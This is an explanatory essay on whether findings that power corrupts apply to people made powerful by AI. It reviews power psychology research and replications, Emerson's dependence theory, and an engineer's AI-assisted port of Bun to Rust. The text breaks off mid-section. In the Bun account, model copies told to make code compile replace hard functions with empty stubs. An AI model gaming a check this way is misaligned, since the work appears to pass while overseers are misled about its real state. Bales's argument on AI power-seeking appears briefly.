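# Does the evidence that power corrupts apply to people made powerful by AI?

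## What does the claim that power corrupts say about people with powerful AI?

The idea that power makes people worse has a long history in political thought, and its best-known form comes from the English historian Lord Acton, who wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Since the early 1970s, social psychologists have tested the idea by giving some people control over others, or reminding them of a time when they had it, and comparing their behaviour with that of people without such control. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, a psychology paper on people in high positions, reports that this work has found powerful people to be less ready to take other people's perspectives, less compassionate, less concerned with keeping close relationships, more cynical, and quicker to treat others as objects. However, *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm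 and Antonakis (2014), notes that the consequences of power are "not always predictably negative".

An AI-amplified individual is a person who, by directing AI systems, can do what used to take a large team, a company or a state. If power corrupts, such a person looks dangerous. But psychologists have mostly studied students and managers, and historians have studied rulers, and an AI-amplified individual may resemble none of them. They may have no subordinates, and other people may not know what they can do. Their capability may reach further than any manager's or even any ruler's has, and it may be impossible to take away.

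### The argument about augmentation

The worry matters most in a debate about how to avoid the dangers of advanced AI. Some people in that debate favour intelligence augmentation, which means raising what humans can do, by tools or biology, instead of building AI that acts on its own. Against them one can argue as follows:

1. Augmentation is supposed to be safer than autonomous AI.
2. Augmented people would hold great power.
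3. Power corrupts the people who hold it.
4. So augmented people may be no safer than autonomous AI.

One committed supporter of augmentation is tsvibt, a blogger who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt considers whether amplification would lower the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. The post credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AGI would be lethal, with proposing amplification as a main way out, perhaps the main one, provided that the world first manages to delay AGI. As tsvibt understands it, Yudkowsky hopes that much smarter people could solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. tsvibt adds that a world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less motive to risk building AGI, and that smarter AI researchers would understand sooner what they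 were building. Another of tsvibt's arguments uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps.

The objections come from the same author, who supports amplification. *HIA and X-risk part 2* deliberately argues the other side. The author does not believe many of the points as stated, but says some of them "give me some real pause". Several concern character. People who choose amplification for themselves may be unusually reckless, selfish or sure of themselves to begin with. The smartest people around may fall in love with their own abilities, misjudge when it is all right to break a norm, and stop listening to advice. An early group of them might form a close community whose members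 no longer check each other's faults. The post also objects more generally that amplification makes people more capable without making them wiser. Its example is a three-year-old, who would cause little trouble with an adult's strength and self-control but would be a disaster with the strength alone.

Neither post draws on the psychology of power. "Power corrupts" is a stronger claim than either post makes, because it means that a decent person will behave worse after becoming powerful. The child in the example has the same character as before but can do more, which would be dangerous even if Acton were entirely wrong. People who were reckless before they sought amplification have not been changed by it either. Of the points in the second post, the one about overconfidence comes closest to Acton's claim, since there the ability itself causes the harm.

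Greater ability also doesn't always bring power. Psychologists commonly define power as asymmetric control over valued resources, so nobody would gain power if everybody's abilities rose by the same amount. tsvibt answers the worry in roughly this way: a small group with sole access to an empowering technology "might start morally deviating", but wide access strengthens the majority that holds deviants in check. So the argument that power corrupts applies when augmentation is scarce, or when some people get it well before others.

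The conclusion that people with powerful AI are "no safer than autonomous AI" depends on how dangerous autonomous AI is. Both posts assume that building artificial general intelligence without first solving alignment kills everyone. On that assumption, a person could become much worse and still be safer than autonomous AI. Someone who thinks autonomous AI will probably behave well would need much less corruption to conclude that the person is no safer. Experiments on people inform only the human side of this comparison.

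### One engineer and a great deal of code

Both posts are about making people themselves more intelligent by any method, though the second names reprogenetics (choosing or altering the genes of future children) as the most likely one. AI tools work differently. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" broadly enough to include AI advisers, but they distinguish enhancements, which change how a person's mind works, from tools. A calculator gives the right answer without improving anyone's arithmetic. This distinction weakens one reply to the objection about wisdom, tsvibt's argument that judgement is itself a difficult cognitive task and should improve as people become more intelligent. That may be true of people whose brains have been changed, but an engineer who directs a hundred AI systems has the same brain as before, and any gain in judgement would have to come from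 advice the engineer chooses to take.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) documents a case of such direction. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner, its creator, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and ran about 50 automated workflows, most of them one after another, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once.

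He began with about three hours of conversation with the model, which it turned into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one copy of the model wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At its peak the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Two days after the first full run of Bun's tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, which retells Sumner's account, reports that the translation itself took about two days, so most of the 11 days went into making the result work.

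Sumner was busy throughout, reading outputs and, when something went wrong, changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, copies of the model overwrote each other's work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to add a rule against it.

Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. If "small" means four people working 230 days each, that is 920 working days against his 11, or more than eighty to one. This ratio deserves some suspicion because Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, as he discloses, and nobody ran a team alongside him for comparison. The task also suited the method unusually well, because it was a mechanical translation and a test suite with a million checks already existed to catch mistakes. Matching a small team falls slightly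 short of the definition of an AI-amplified individual, so the case is at the lower edge of the category. It does show the asymmetry, however, because he had a model that the public did not yet have.

The port let Sumner do a very large project without asking a team to do it, but it gave him no control over anyone's pay or prospects, so he didn't gain power in the psychologists' sense. Researchers call the freedom he gained personal power, and control over other people social power. Whether the two have the same effects is a separate question.

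### How researchers study power

The evidence comes in four kinds, and they differ in how closely they approach a person like Sumner.

The easiest method is recall. The researcher asks some people to write about a time when they had power over someone else, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, required at least 300 characters and told participants that power meant evaluating another person or controlling that person's ability to get something he or she wanted. Galinsky and two co-authors used the method early on, in *From power to action* (2003). In one of their experiments, people who had written about having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces. Recall changes only people's sense of power, meaning how powerful they feel, and gives them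 no actual power.

Experiments that assign roles come closer, because one participant actually receives control over other people's work or rewards. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a study in which half the participants learned that they would control their subordinates and the rewards from a group task, while the other half learned that control would be equal. Power increased an exploitative, entitled kind of narcissism, which made participants more willing to misuse power, but only if they had high testosterone at the start.

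Surveys and field studies have tested the claim on people in real jobs. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful was associated with more self-interest in people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and with less in people with a strong one. Another study ran an experiment at work with 108 managers and leaders over 10 working days. On half of the days they did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and on the other half they did a neutral one. In a post for the LSE blog, the researchers describe the results as largely in line with Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt.

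Historical cases involve the most power, but its effects are hardest to isolate in them. Writing in the anarchist newspaper Freedom (1992), a reviewer of two books on power argued that positions of power attract the ambitious and the ruthless, and also that honest people who reach such positions can quickly go bad. Both could be true, and we can't separate the two explanations by listing tyrants. Experimenters can separate them by assigning power at random. For AI, the first explanation makes the risk depend on who gets hold of the strongest systems, while the second applies to anyone who does.

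Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, reviewed 339 studies of how power affects behaviour and attitudes towards other people. Researchers induced power in 82.3% of the studies, mostly through recall or assigned roles, and measured power that people already had in 16.5%; the few remaining studies did both. Only 120 studies specified the power of both parties, and 112 of those included a powerful person dealing with a weaker one. Just four included two powerful people dealing with each other, so the review offers very little evidence about a world with many AI-amplified individuals. Because it included only studies with an outcome for other people, it can't be used to tell how often researchers have studied powerful people when they are alone.

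Several laboratory effects of power have replicated poorly. When Lammers and colleagues used the recall task with online participants, it had no overall effect on disobedience (146 people) or on the acceptability of breaking a speed limit (100 people). Power increased each only among people who found the memory easy to retrieve. This caution comes from researchers who think the method works, including Galinsky.

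### What Kipnis found

David Kipnis, an American social psychologist, started the modern literature with an experiment he published in 1972 as "Does Power Corrupt?". MacLellan (2013) describes it in detail in a bachelor's thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Twenty-eight business students were each assigned the role of a manager who had to keep workers productive from a distance. Half of them had what Kipnis called institutional powers, meaning they could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker. The other half could use only persuasion.

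The managers with institutional powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and relied on persuasion in 32 of them, or 16%. The managers without such powers relied on persuasion every time, but only because they had no other means. The 16% figure is more informative, because it shows how seldom managers relied on persuasion when they had something quicker.

Afterwards, managers with institutional powers rated their workers significantly lower on ability, value to the company, and whether they would rehire or promote them. The more often a manager had tried to influence a worker, the less the manager valued that worker. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, while managers with powers tended to attribute it to something external, such as pay. When asked whether they would like to meet the worker for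 a coffee or a Coke, 79% of managers without powers said yes, compared with 35% of those with them.

One can read these results as a sequence in which people who can compel others do so, then see the workers' effort as their own achievement. Workers who seem to work only when pushed then look less admirable and make poor company. Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups, and Mead (2018), in the paper behind the Melbourne study, takes this to mean that a rise in self-regard does not explain the effect. The sequence is plausible, but the experiment does not establish its order, because managers might have pushed hardest the workers they already thought poorly of.

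The study was also small. With 14 managers in each half, the difference over coffee was about five people against eleven, and the 198 attempts came from only 14 people. All the managers were business students. MacLellan asked a group of experts but could find no published replication by 2013, and his own pilot had seven participants. He counted almost no use of institutional power, but every participant who had it offered the workers a raise, which was one of the powers on the list. His pilot is therefore not evidence for or against Kipnis.

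The "corruption" here is mild. People with power became a little contemptuous of those beneath them and kept their distance, but nobody stole anything or hurt anyone. Even this effect might not apply to someone made powerful by AI, because their setting might be different.

Most of Kipnis's measures concerned how managers treated their workers or what they thought of them, and the managers with institutional powers could reward or punish those workers. Sumner had no human subordinates. Copies of the model wrote his code, and they had no pay or promotion to lose.

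The cases also differ in who is watching. Kipnis's managers knew they were in a study and that a researcher would collect their answers. Sumner's port was fairly public too, since his translation guide reached the discussion site Hacker News while the work was going on. Other people with AI systems may have no audience, and someone who does a company's work alone has no employees to notice what they are doing.

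The amounts of money were tiny: in MacLellan's version, managers could change pay by two dollars a round. An unwise decision by Sumner could affect everyone who runs Bun, and someone who could do the work of a state would have far larger effects.

The experiments also cover only short periods of power. Laboratory power lasts for a session, and recalled power for about as long as it takes to write a paragraph. The field experiment on managers ran for two working weeks. The laboratory has no counterpart to Sumner's 11 days or to the decades for which a person might hold powerful AI, and its sessions are too short for people to form habits or face the consequences of their mistakes.

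Security is the hardest difference to classify. Kipnis gave the managers power that lasted only until the end of the session, as they presumably expected. Sumner's capability depended on a company that could have withdrawn the model. A person who ran a capable system on their own machines would need nobody's permission, and their power would be secure in the sense that they would not have to fear losing it.

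### When a finding carries over

Extrapolating means applying a finding to people or situations outside the range researchers studied. It is unavoidable here because there are no experiments on people with the capabilities of a state. It is reasonable under two conditions.

The evidence that power corrupts applies to people with powerful AI only if the mechanism behind the effect still operates. If Kipnis's managers went wrong because compelling workers made them think less of those workers, the same cause is absent for an engineer with no workers. The social psychologist Susan Fiske, however, says in Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* that "power allows people to act freely", and if the problem is this lack of restraint, having no subordinates makes no difference. The entitlement in the Melbourne study is a third possible explanation, and it is not obvious whether it depends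 on having someone to feel superior to. Most experiments on power cannot show which explanation is right, because they gave people control over others and freedom from restraint together.

The new case should also not lie far outside the tested range. Experiments of this type usually compare only two levels of power, which isn't enough to show how the effect changes at higher levels. The effect might keep growing with power, level off once a person feels comfortably in charge, or reverse. A difference between a student who can dock someone two dollars and one who can't is compatible with all three. Extrapolating from that difference to a person made powerful by AI therefore means assuming a trend with very little data to support it.

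If the new case fails these conditions, the effect of power is unknown and could as easily be larger than in the laboratory as smaller. We can narrow the uncertainty with evidence from people who share one feature of the new situation, such as people who could cheat without anyone finding out, people who came into enough money to stop needing others, and rulers whom nobody could remove. Each group differs from people made powerful by AI in other ways, and studying one feature at a time won't show whether the features strengthen or cancel one another in combination.

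## Does power corrupt when it is not power over other people?

Kipnis's managers had social power over their workers, while Sumner gained only personal power. Personal power is freedom from other people's control, which lets someone turn down an order or finish a project alone. Real managers usually have some of both, so comparing them with their staff can't show which kind changes behaviour.

AI could give someone a department head's freedom without power over staff. A person who once needed a department to finish a year's work might now finish it alone. That would remove whatever harm comes from commanding people, but it might also remove a restraint, since managers need their staff to turn up for work.

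*Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* reports four experiments, with 2,744 participants in all, on what people expect of the powerful. Participants expected an imaginary person to behave less morally when he had more autonomy, meaning control over his own resources, or more influence, meaning control over other people's. If he evaded tax, they were also readier to call it intentional and to recommend a harsher punishment. These expectations may be right, but they aren't evidence of how people with autonomy or influence actually behave.

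### Stereotyping a woman in a story

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), in *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, compared the effects of social and personal power. In their experiment, 113 students thought about having social or personal power, or did a neutral task, and then gave their impression of a woman in a short story. The researchers measured stereotyping by how typically feminine the students thought she was. They reported that personal power increased stereotyping and social power reduced it, while both increased behavioural approach, a readiness to act and pursue rewards. They reported the same pattern in a large field study.

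They reasoned that a manager's results depend on the team, so it helps to notice that one member is careful and another is quick, and a stereotype is a poor guide to that. A person who needs nobody loses nothing by relying on the stereotype. On this view, having subordinates does a boss some good because it gives the boss a reason to pay attention to people, and an engineer who replaces a team with AI loses that reason.

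One can also argue the opposite, that social power increases stereotyping. Susan Fiske, who stresses how freely the powerful can act, has also proposed that they stereotype others to keep control and justify their position. Lai (2023), in *The effects of social vs. personal power*, points out that this motive seems especially relevant to people whose power comes from their relations with others. The engineer without a team would then have less motive to stereotype than a manager.

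Another problem with the 2009 paper is that one of its three authors, Diederik Stapel, fabricated data on a large scale. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), three committees established fraud in 55 of his publications from Groningen and Tilburg and found signs of it in 11 older ones. Levelt, who chaired one of the committees, wrote in a letter that they had examined all 137 of his publications, so they established fraud in about 40% of them. His name on a paper therefore doesn't by itself prove that the data were invented, but the 2009 paper appeared after his earliest publication with confirmed fraud, which Univers' *Levelt* (2012) dates to 2004. The final report lists the contaminated works, and it would be worth checking that list before relying on the 2009 figures.

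Mayiwar and Lai, in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019), repeated the experiment with 295 new participants. Those who thought about social power again stereotyped less than those who thought about personal power, but the effects were considerably smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Neither kind of power produced the rise in readiness to act.

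For AI, we want to know whether people become worse than they were before they had the capability, so comparing personal power with the control group matters more than comparing it with social power. A gap between personal and social power wouldn't show this, because it could arise entirely from social power making people more attentive. In that case, an engineer who had never managed anyone would lose nothing by working with AI, and a manager who replaced a team with AI would lose at most the extra attentiveness that came with the team.

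Members of the original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the replication largely supported their findings, because social and personal power had again led to different levels of stereotyping but similar levels of readiness to act. They attributed the weaker stereotyping result to an unreliable measure, and said a change in the instructions explained why the replication found no effect of power on readiness to act.

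The point about the measure is reasonable, since random error shrinks differences between groups. But Mayiwar and Lai measured stereotyping the same way as the original study, by how typically feminine the woman seemed, so an unreliable measure is also a reason to doubt the 2009 result, which came from six groups of about 19 students each. The claim about readiness to act is weaker, because levels of it would also be similar if neither kind of power had any effect.

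Lai later recruited 377 people through Facebook and LinkedIn, had them rate their own social and personal power, and asked for their impression of either poor people or rich people. On average, they thought the poor were warmer and the rich more competent. The gap in warmth was larger among participants with more personal power, and her analysis linked social power to a larger gap in competence. Both kinds of power were therefore associated with stereotyping, but on different traits, and Lai concludes that it is hard to tell from her results which kind promotes more of it.

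So there is weak evidence that people who feel independent of others stereotype more than people who feel in charge of others, and no good evidence that they stereotype more than anybody else.

### Three surveys about control over one's own life

In 2018, a team of Polish and British psychologists published three surveys in the paper on people in high positions that lists power's effects on compassion and close relationships. They studied aggression and exploitation, which are worse than stereotyping, and measured personal control, the sense of being able to steer one's own life, instead of personal power. They predicted that power over others would be associated with worse behaviour and personal control with better behaviour.

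Their first survey covered 793 people in Poland, mostly young women. One question measured how much power over others participants felt they had, and three measured personal control. The researchers measured verbal aggression by asking how much participants agreed with statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with ...".

People who felt more power over others were also more verbally aggressive, although the correlation was small (0.18). Personal control had almost no correlation with aggression (0.01). But the two kinds of power were fairly strongly correlated with each other (0.44), so each could have been hiding the effect of the other. The researchers put both into one statistical model, which in effect compares people who have equal power over others but differ in personal control, and vice versa. In the model, each extra point of power over others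 went with 0.21 points more aggression, and each extra point of personal control with 0.17 points less.

The second survey asked 445 US employees about exploiting people, with statements such as "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others". The pattern was the same but weaker. Exploitativeness rose by 0.11 for each point of power over others and fell by 0.12 for each point of personal control, though the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

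The third survey is the most useful, because the researchers chose people by their actual position. Interviewers visited 557 employees at work in Poland: 194 ordinary employees, 201 junior or middle managers and 162 senior managers. Senior managers felt they had much more power over others than ordinary employees did, and somewhat more personal control. Yet the three levels did not differ significantly in how aggressive or exploitative people said they were. This is odd if high positions corrupt, and the researchers explained it by two opposing influences.

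The model first estimates how much more power over others and personal control senior managers felt than ordinary employees did. It then estimates how strongly each feeling is associated with a combined measure of aggression and exploitation. Multiplying the two estimates for each feeling gives how much of the difference between the groups on that measure the feeling accounts for.

| Senior managers compared with ordinary employees | Difference in feeling | Change in bad behaviour per point | Result |
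|---|---|---|---|
| Through power over others | +2.65 | +0.16 | +0.42 |
| Through personal control | +0.89 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Everything else about the position | | | +0.10 |
| Total | | | +0.24 |

The figures don't multiply and add up exactly because of rounding. The total is slightly positive and again just misses significance (p = 0.06). A point of personal control goes with a larger change in behaviour than a point of power does, but a senior position brings three times as much extra power as extra control, so power's bad influence is slightly larger. For middle managers, the parts for power and control were +0.28 and −0.14.

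Suppose an AI system gives an ordinary employee a senior manager's personal control but no power over anyone. If the figures described causes, only the −0.27 would apply, and the employee would behave better than before. At 0.16 per point, about 1.7 points of power over others would cancel this benefit, which is close to the 1.77 points that separated middle managers from ordinary employees in the survey. On this reading, AI improves its user's behaviour until it gives them about as much power over other people as a middle manager has.

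That reading isn't safe to rely on, for several reasons.

 

The surveys can't show what causes what, as the researchers acknowledge. Aggressive people may simply feel more powerful over others and less in control of their own lives. Companies may also promote people who already have a strong sense of power and control.

All the evidence about behaviour comes from what people said about themselves, and people who are content with life may describe themselves more favourably. The benefit of personal control also depends heavily on the statistical model. Before the researchers adjusted for power over others, the correlation between control and bad behaviour ranged from −0.10 to 0.01 across the three surveys. The adjustment makes sense here, because someone who gains capability without subordinates gains control but no more power over others. But how well it works depends on how well the questions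 separate feelings of control from feelings of power over others, which usually occur together, and the first survey measured one of them with a single question.

Feeling in control is also different from being capable. An engineer might direct a hundred AI systems and still worry that the company supplying them will cut off access, or that the next model will do the whole job. Senior managers already averaged 5.33 out of 6 on power over others and 5.02 out of 6 on personal control, so the scale leaves little room for higher scores in the cases that matter most, such as someone who can do the work of a state.

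### Is independence good or bad for people?

The work on stereotyping suggests that independence makes people a little worse, while the surveys suggest that control over one's own life makes them a little better. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

A person can have personal power without personal control, or the reverse. A freelance translator with no boss has a lot of personal power but may not know where next month's rent will come from. A nurse with a strict supervisor, a secure job and a happy family may feel that life is going as planned, despite taking orders all day. The 2009 experiment studied freedom like the translator's, while the 2018 surveys studied confidence like the nurse's. The Polish and British team makes this distinction too, describing its measure as control over one's life "rather than independence from others".

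The outcomes differ too. Stereotyping often comes from not looking closely at someone, whereas aggression and exploitation involve wanting something from a person or being in conflict with them. People who need nobody could easily stereotype more but attack and exploit less, because they have less reason to study other people and also less reason to fight or use them.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Based on their surveys, the Polish and British team would expect power over others to increase stereotyping, but Lammers, Stoker and Stapel reported that it reduced stereotyping. The replication supports neither view, because social power didn't significantly raise or lower stereotyping compared with the control condition.

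If both lines of research are roughly right, a person made independent by AI would be more careless than hostile toward other people. Such an engineer might release a change that breaks thousands of programs without wondering who uses them. This carelessness is a nuisance at the scale of one team's work, but it could be very harmful in someone with a state's capabilities, and surveys of aggression would not detect it.

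### What people want power for

Many people who seek power may want it mainly for the freedom, which is a further reason for optimism. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, cite work that Lammers and others published in 2016, in which people who could increase either their autonomy or their influence were more likely to choose autonomy. Gaining autonomy could also satisfy their wish for power. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, describes two studies by van Dijke and Poppe in which participants wanted to depend less on others but were not particularly keen to have more power over them.

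Until now, people have often gained freedom at work by becoming somebody's boss. If AI provides that freedom directly, people who only wanted freedom can skip the promotion and avoid whatever harm comes from commanding others. They might also seek no further power, since they already have what they wanted.

Leach and colleagues also tested whether freedom makes people feel influential. They combined data from 298 new participants and 498 participants in earlier studies, who had recalled an event in which they had or lacked one kind of power. Participants rated how much influence and autonomy they had had during the event. They reported somewhat more influence in events where they were free of others' control than in events where others controlled them, but no more than in neutral events, such as a trip to the grocery shop.

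That comparison is based on 208 people, and its margin of error is so wide that there could still be a sizeable difference. It also relies partly on the 2009 data. A second study measured power and control in 266 students with questionnaires and found that the two were only weakly correlated (0.21), and even less so at higher levels of power.

So in ordinary life, having a lot of freedom doesn't seem to make people feel that they control others. But in the ordinary events the participants remembered, freedom from other people brought few new ways to affect them. AI gives its user both freedom and new ways to affect others. Average preferences are also less reassuring when one person can do a great deal, because even if nineteen people in twenty use AI to be left alone, the twentieth can still cause most of the harm.

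### From "power to" to "power over"

Philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to do things, from "power over", the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. This distinction fits AI better than the psychologists' distinction between personal and social power. Overbeck treats personal power as "power to" and social power as "power over", but the match is loose for personal power if it is defined as freedom from other people's control. Sumner's "power to" grew enormously when he could suddenly do a small team's work, but his independence grew much less because he still worked for a company that could have taken the model away.

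Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why the difference between power over people and power to do things matters morally. Illegitimate power over someone necessarily leaves that person with less power, but gaining the power to do things need not reduce anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do far more, and the cured patients can do more as well. Even power over people can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

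Sumner's port clearly belongs with the cure for cancer, since nobody had to obey him for it to work.

Overbeck also reports an objection from the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that if we think of power only as the ability to do things, we lose sight of the conflict between people that was the reason for studying power. Applied to AI, the objection is that the term "power to" describes a capability before anyone has used it on somebody else.

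Bales gives two reasons why an agent that wants to achieve things might go on to seek power over people. It could use their labour and stop them from getting in the way. Bales is writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but both reasons also apply to a person with AI. That person should need other people's labour less as the AI does more of the work, but might still want to stop them from interfering. Someone who can do the work of a thousand employees can still be sued, outvoted or arrested.

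How far someone would go depends on what they want. Bales distinguishes narrow goals, such as giving advice on a single share trade, from goals that cover long periods and large parts of the world, such as making as much money as possible. Moving Bun to Rust was a narrow goal, and controlling other people would not have helped Sumner reach it. Someone who wanted to remake an industry or a country would meet opposition and have a reason to use AI against it.

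Persuasion is perhaps the most direct way to gain power over other people with AI. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donor who gives because of an AI's arguments has done something they would not otherwise have done, which is what "power over" means. The person directing the AI needs no authority over the donor and may never learn the donor's name. Ordinary persuasion is often legitimate, and a charity that raises more money this way has not corrupted anyone. But someone could use the same system to win votes or to turn a regulator's colleagues against her.

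Hacking turns the power to do things into power over people even more abruptly. Attackers often break into programs through memory errors like those that had been crashing Bun. Someone whose AI is good at finding these errors can fix their own software or break into someone else's. An intruder who locks a hospital's patient records can make the hospital pay, and while the records are locked has more control over its managers than most employers have over their staff.

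People can also gain power over others without any hostile act, if those others come to depend on them. Overbeck describes a theory in which one party has power over another if it holds something the other needs and can't get elsewhere. Someone who single-handedly maintains software that millions of people rely on may gain this kind of power by being good at the job, depending on how easily the users could switch to something else. If they couldn't switch, the maintainer could set terms for them without having hired, threatened or persuaded anyone.

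People who convert their capability in these ways have social power again, so the evidence on power over others applies to them more directly than to Sumner. It may still not apply fully, because Kipnis's managers tried to influence particular workers and then judged them, and his result may depend on that contact. A person who steers thousands of strangers through an AI system might never form an opinion of any of them. Nobody in these studies held that kind of power, so we don't know whether the distance would prevent the contempt Kipnis observed or make it easier to harm people.

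## What happens to people who no longer need others?

In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson published a general theory of power that covers the maintainer whose users can't switch to other software. It also covers someone who stops needing other people, as an engineer might after replacing a team with AI. Psychologists have since studied how people treat those they don't depend on.

### Power as the other person's dependence

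Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom. The same man may dominate his brother and obey his boss, so Emerson treated power as a feature of a relationship. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A has this power even without ever using it, and Emerson argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

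power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more when B badly wants something A can provide, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. A's dependence on B works the same way, so each usually has some power over the other. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Emerson defined the cohesion of a relationship, or how strongly it holds the two together, as the average of the two dependences.

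Suppose a man who runs a small publishing house regularly hires the same translator, and a score of 5 means complete dependence. The numbers below are only an illustration, and only the direction of each change matters, because Emerson didn't specify exactly how wanting something and being able to get it elsewhere combine to determine dependence.

| Situation | His dependence on her | Her dependence on him | His power advantage | Cohesion |
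|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| He gets an AI translator | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Other publishers get one too | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| She can publish books herself with AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the publisher gets an AI translator, the woman's power over him falls from 4 to 1, and she can no longer get a later deadline by hinting that she might leave. His power over her stays the same, because she needs him as much as before. His gain in personal power alone has given him an advantage over her.

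When other publishers do the same, she loses her other clients and needs him more, so his advantage grows again without his doing anything. In the last row, AI has made her independent too, so neither has an advantage. This supports tsvibt's view that wide access to a technology is safer than narrow access. But the relationship has also lost most of its cohesion, and they may stop working together.

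Emerson's own example was two children who are each other's only playmates. They will probably take turns. If only one of them befriends a new child, that one needs the other less and slowly comes to dominate. Emerson thought this could happen without any of the children understanding why. The publisher, too, might think he was as fair an employer as ever, and notice only that the translator had become easier to deal with.

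### Whom people pay attention to

Emerson's theory predicts who can make whom do things, but not what the publisher will think of the translator once he hardly needs her. Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that people pay close attention to those who control what happens to them. An employee whose bonus depends on her boss has much more reason to learn his moods than he has to learn hers.

*Social power* (Brauer and Bourhis, 2006), a review of theories of power, summarises a fuller version of Fiske's theory that she later published with Dépret. The theory assumes that everyone needs some control over their own life. People who already have it can get by with judging others quickly and carelessly. People who lack it try to get it back by studying whoever has it, looking especially for details that don't fit the stereotype, because those are the most informative. They stop if a bad outcome seems inevitable.

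Fiske's mechanism doesn't require subordinates, unlike the contempt that Kipnis's managers may have learned by compelling workers. On her account, an engineer who works alone would still pay less attention to former colleagues because the work no longer depends on them. Of the explanations for why power makes people worse, this one applies most easily to people with AI.

Bernd Simon and Penelope Oakes objected that the theory doesn't explain what counts as a reward, to whom, or why. They thought people have power when they can get others to work on their projects. By that definition, an engineer who replaces a team with AI gives up power, because no one else is working on the project any more.

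People have reason to pay attention to those they are responsible for, as well as those they depend on. Brauer and Bourhis cite experiments by Overbeck and Park (2001), in which powerful people were more likely to see others as individuals when the situation made them responsible for someone's welfare. A good parent or nurse watches a child or a patient closely without depending on either. A manager who replaces a team with AI loses both reasons, because there are no longer any staff to rely on or look after.

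### Drawing an E on one's forehead

You can draw a capital E on your own forehead so that it reads correctly either to you or to someone facing you. In an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues (2006), people led to feel powerful drew the E from their own point of view more often than people led to feel powerless. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* also reports three more experiments and a correlational study. In two of the additional experiments, powerful people were less likely to allow for others not knowing what they themselves knew. In the third, they were worse at judging other people's emotions.

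The E task measures a general habit of considering other viewpoints rather than an attitude toward subordinates, and it involves no particular other person. This makes it unusually relevant to someone who works alone with AI.

The comparison is less helpful because it can't show whether power made people consider others less or powerlessness made them consider others more. Fiske's account gives at least as much reason to expect the second. An engineer who gets powerful AI usually starts from ordinary dependence, not powerlessness, and becomes independent. If all of the difference came from the powerless group, the experiment would predict no change in the engineer.

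The finding also did badly in a later test. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a number of known psychology experiments at many universities. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public list of replications, includes it as the only replication of the 2006 paper, counts it as failed, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that their replications "did not provide evidence of an effect of power on perspective taking". A failure across many universities should count for more than a success by the team that proposed the effect, so the E task isn't a good reason to expect people with AI to forget other viewpoints.

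### Listening to a stranger's suffering

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex. Each pair sat face to face, about two feet apart, while equipment recorded their heartbeats. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about something in the past five years that had caused them great suffering. About 30% of the stories involved death or serious illness, 20% trouble in a close relationship and 18% family conflict.

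Beforehand, the students had rated their sense of power by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". After each story, the talker and the listener each rated how distressed they had felt, and the listener also rated how much compassion they had felt.

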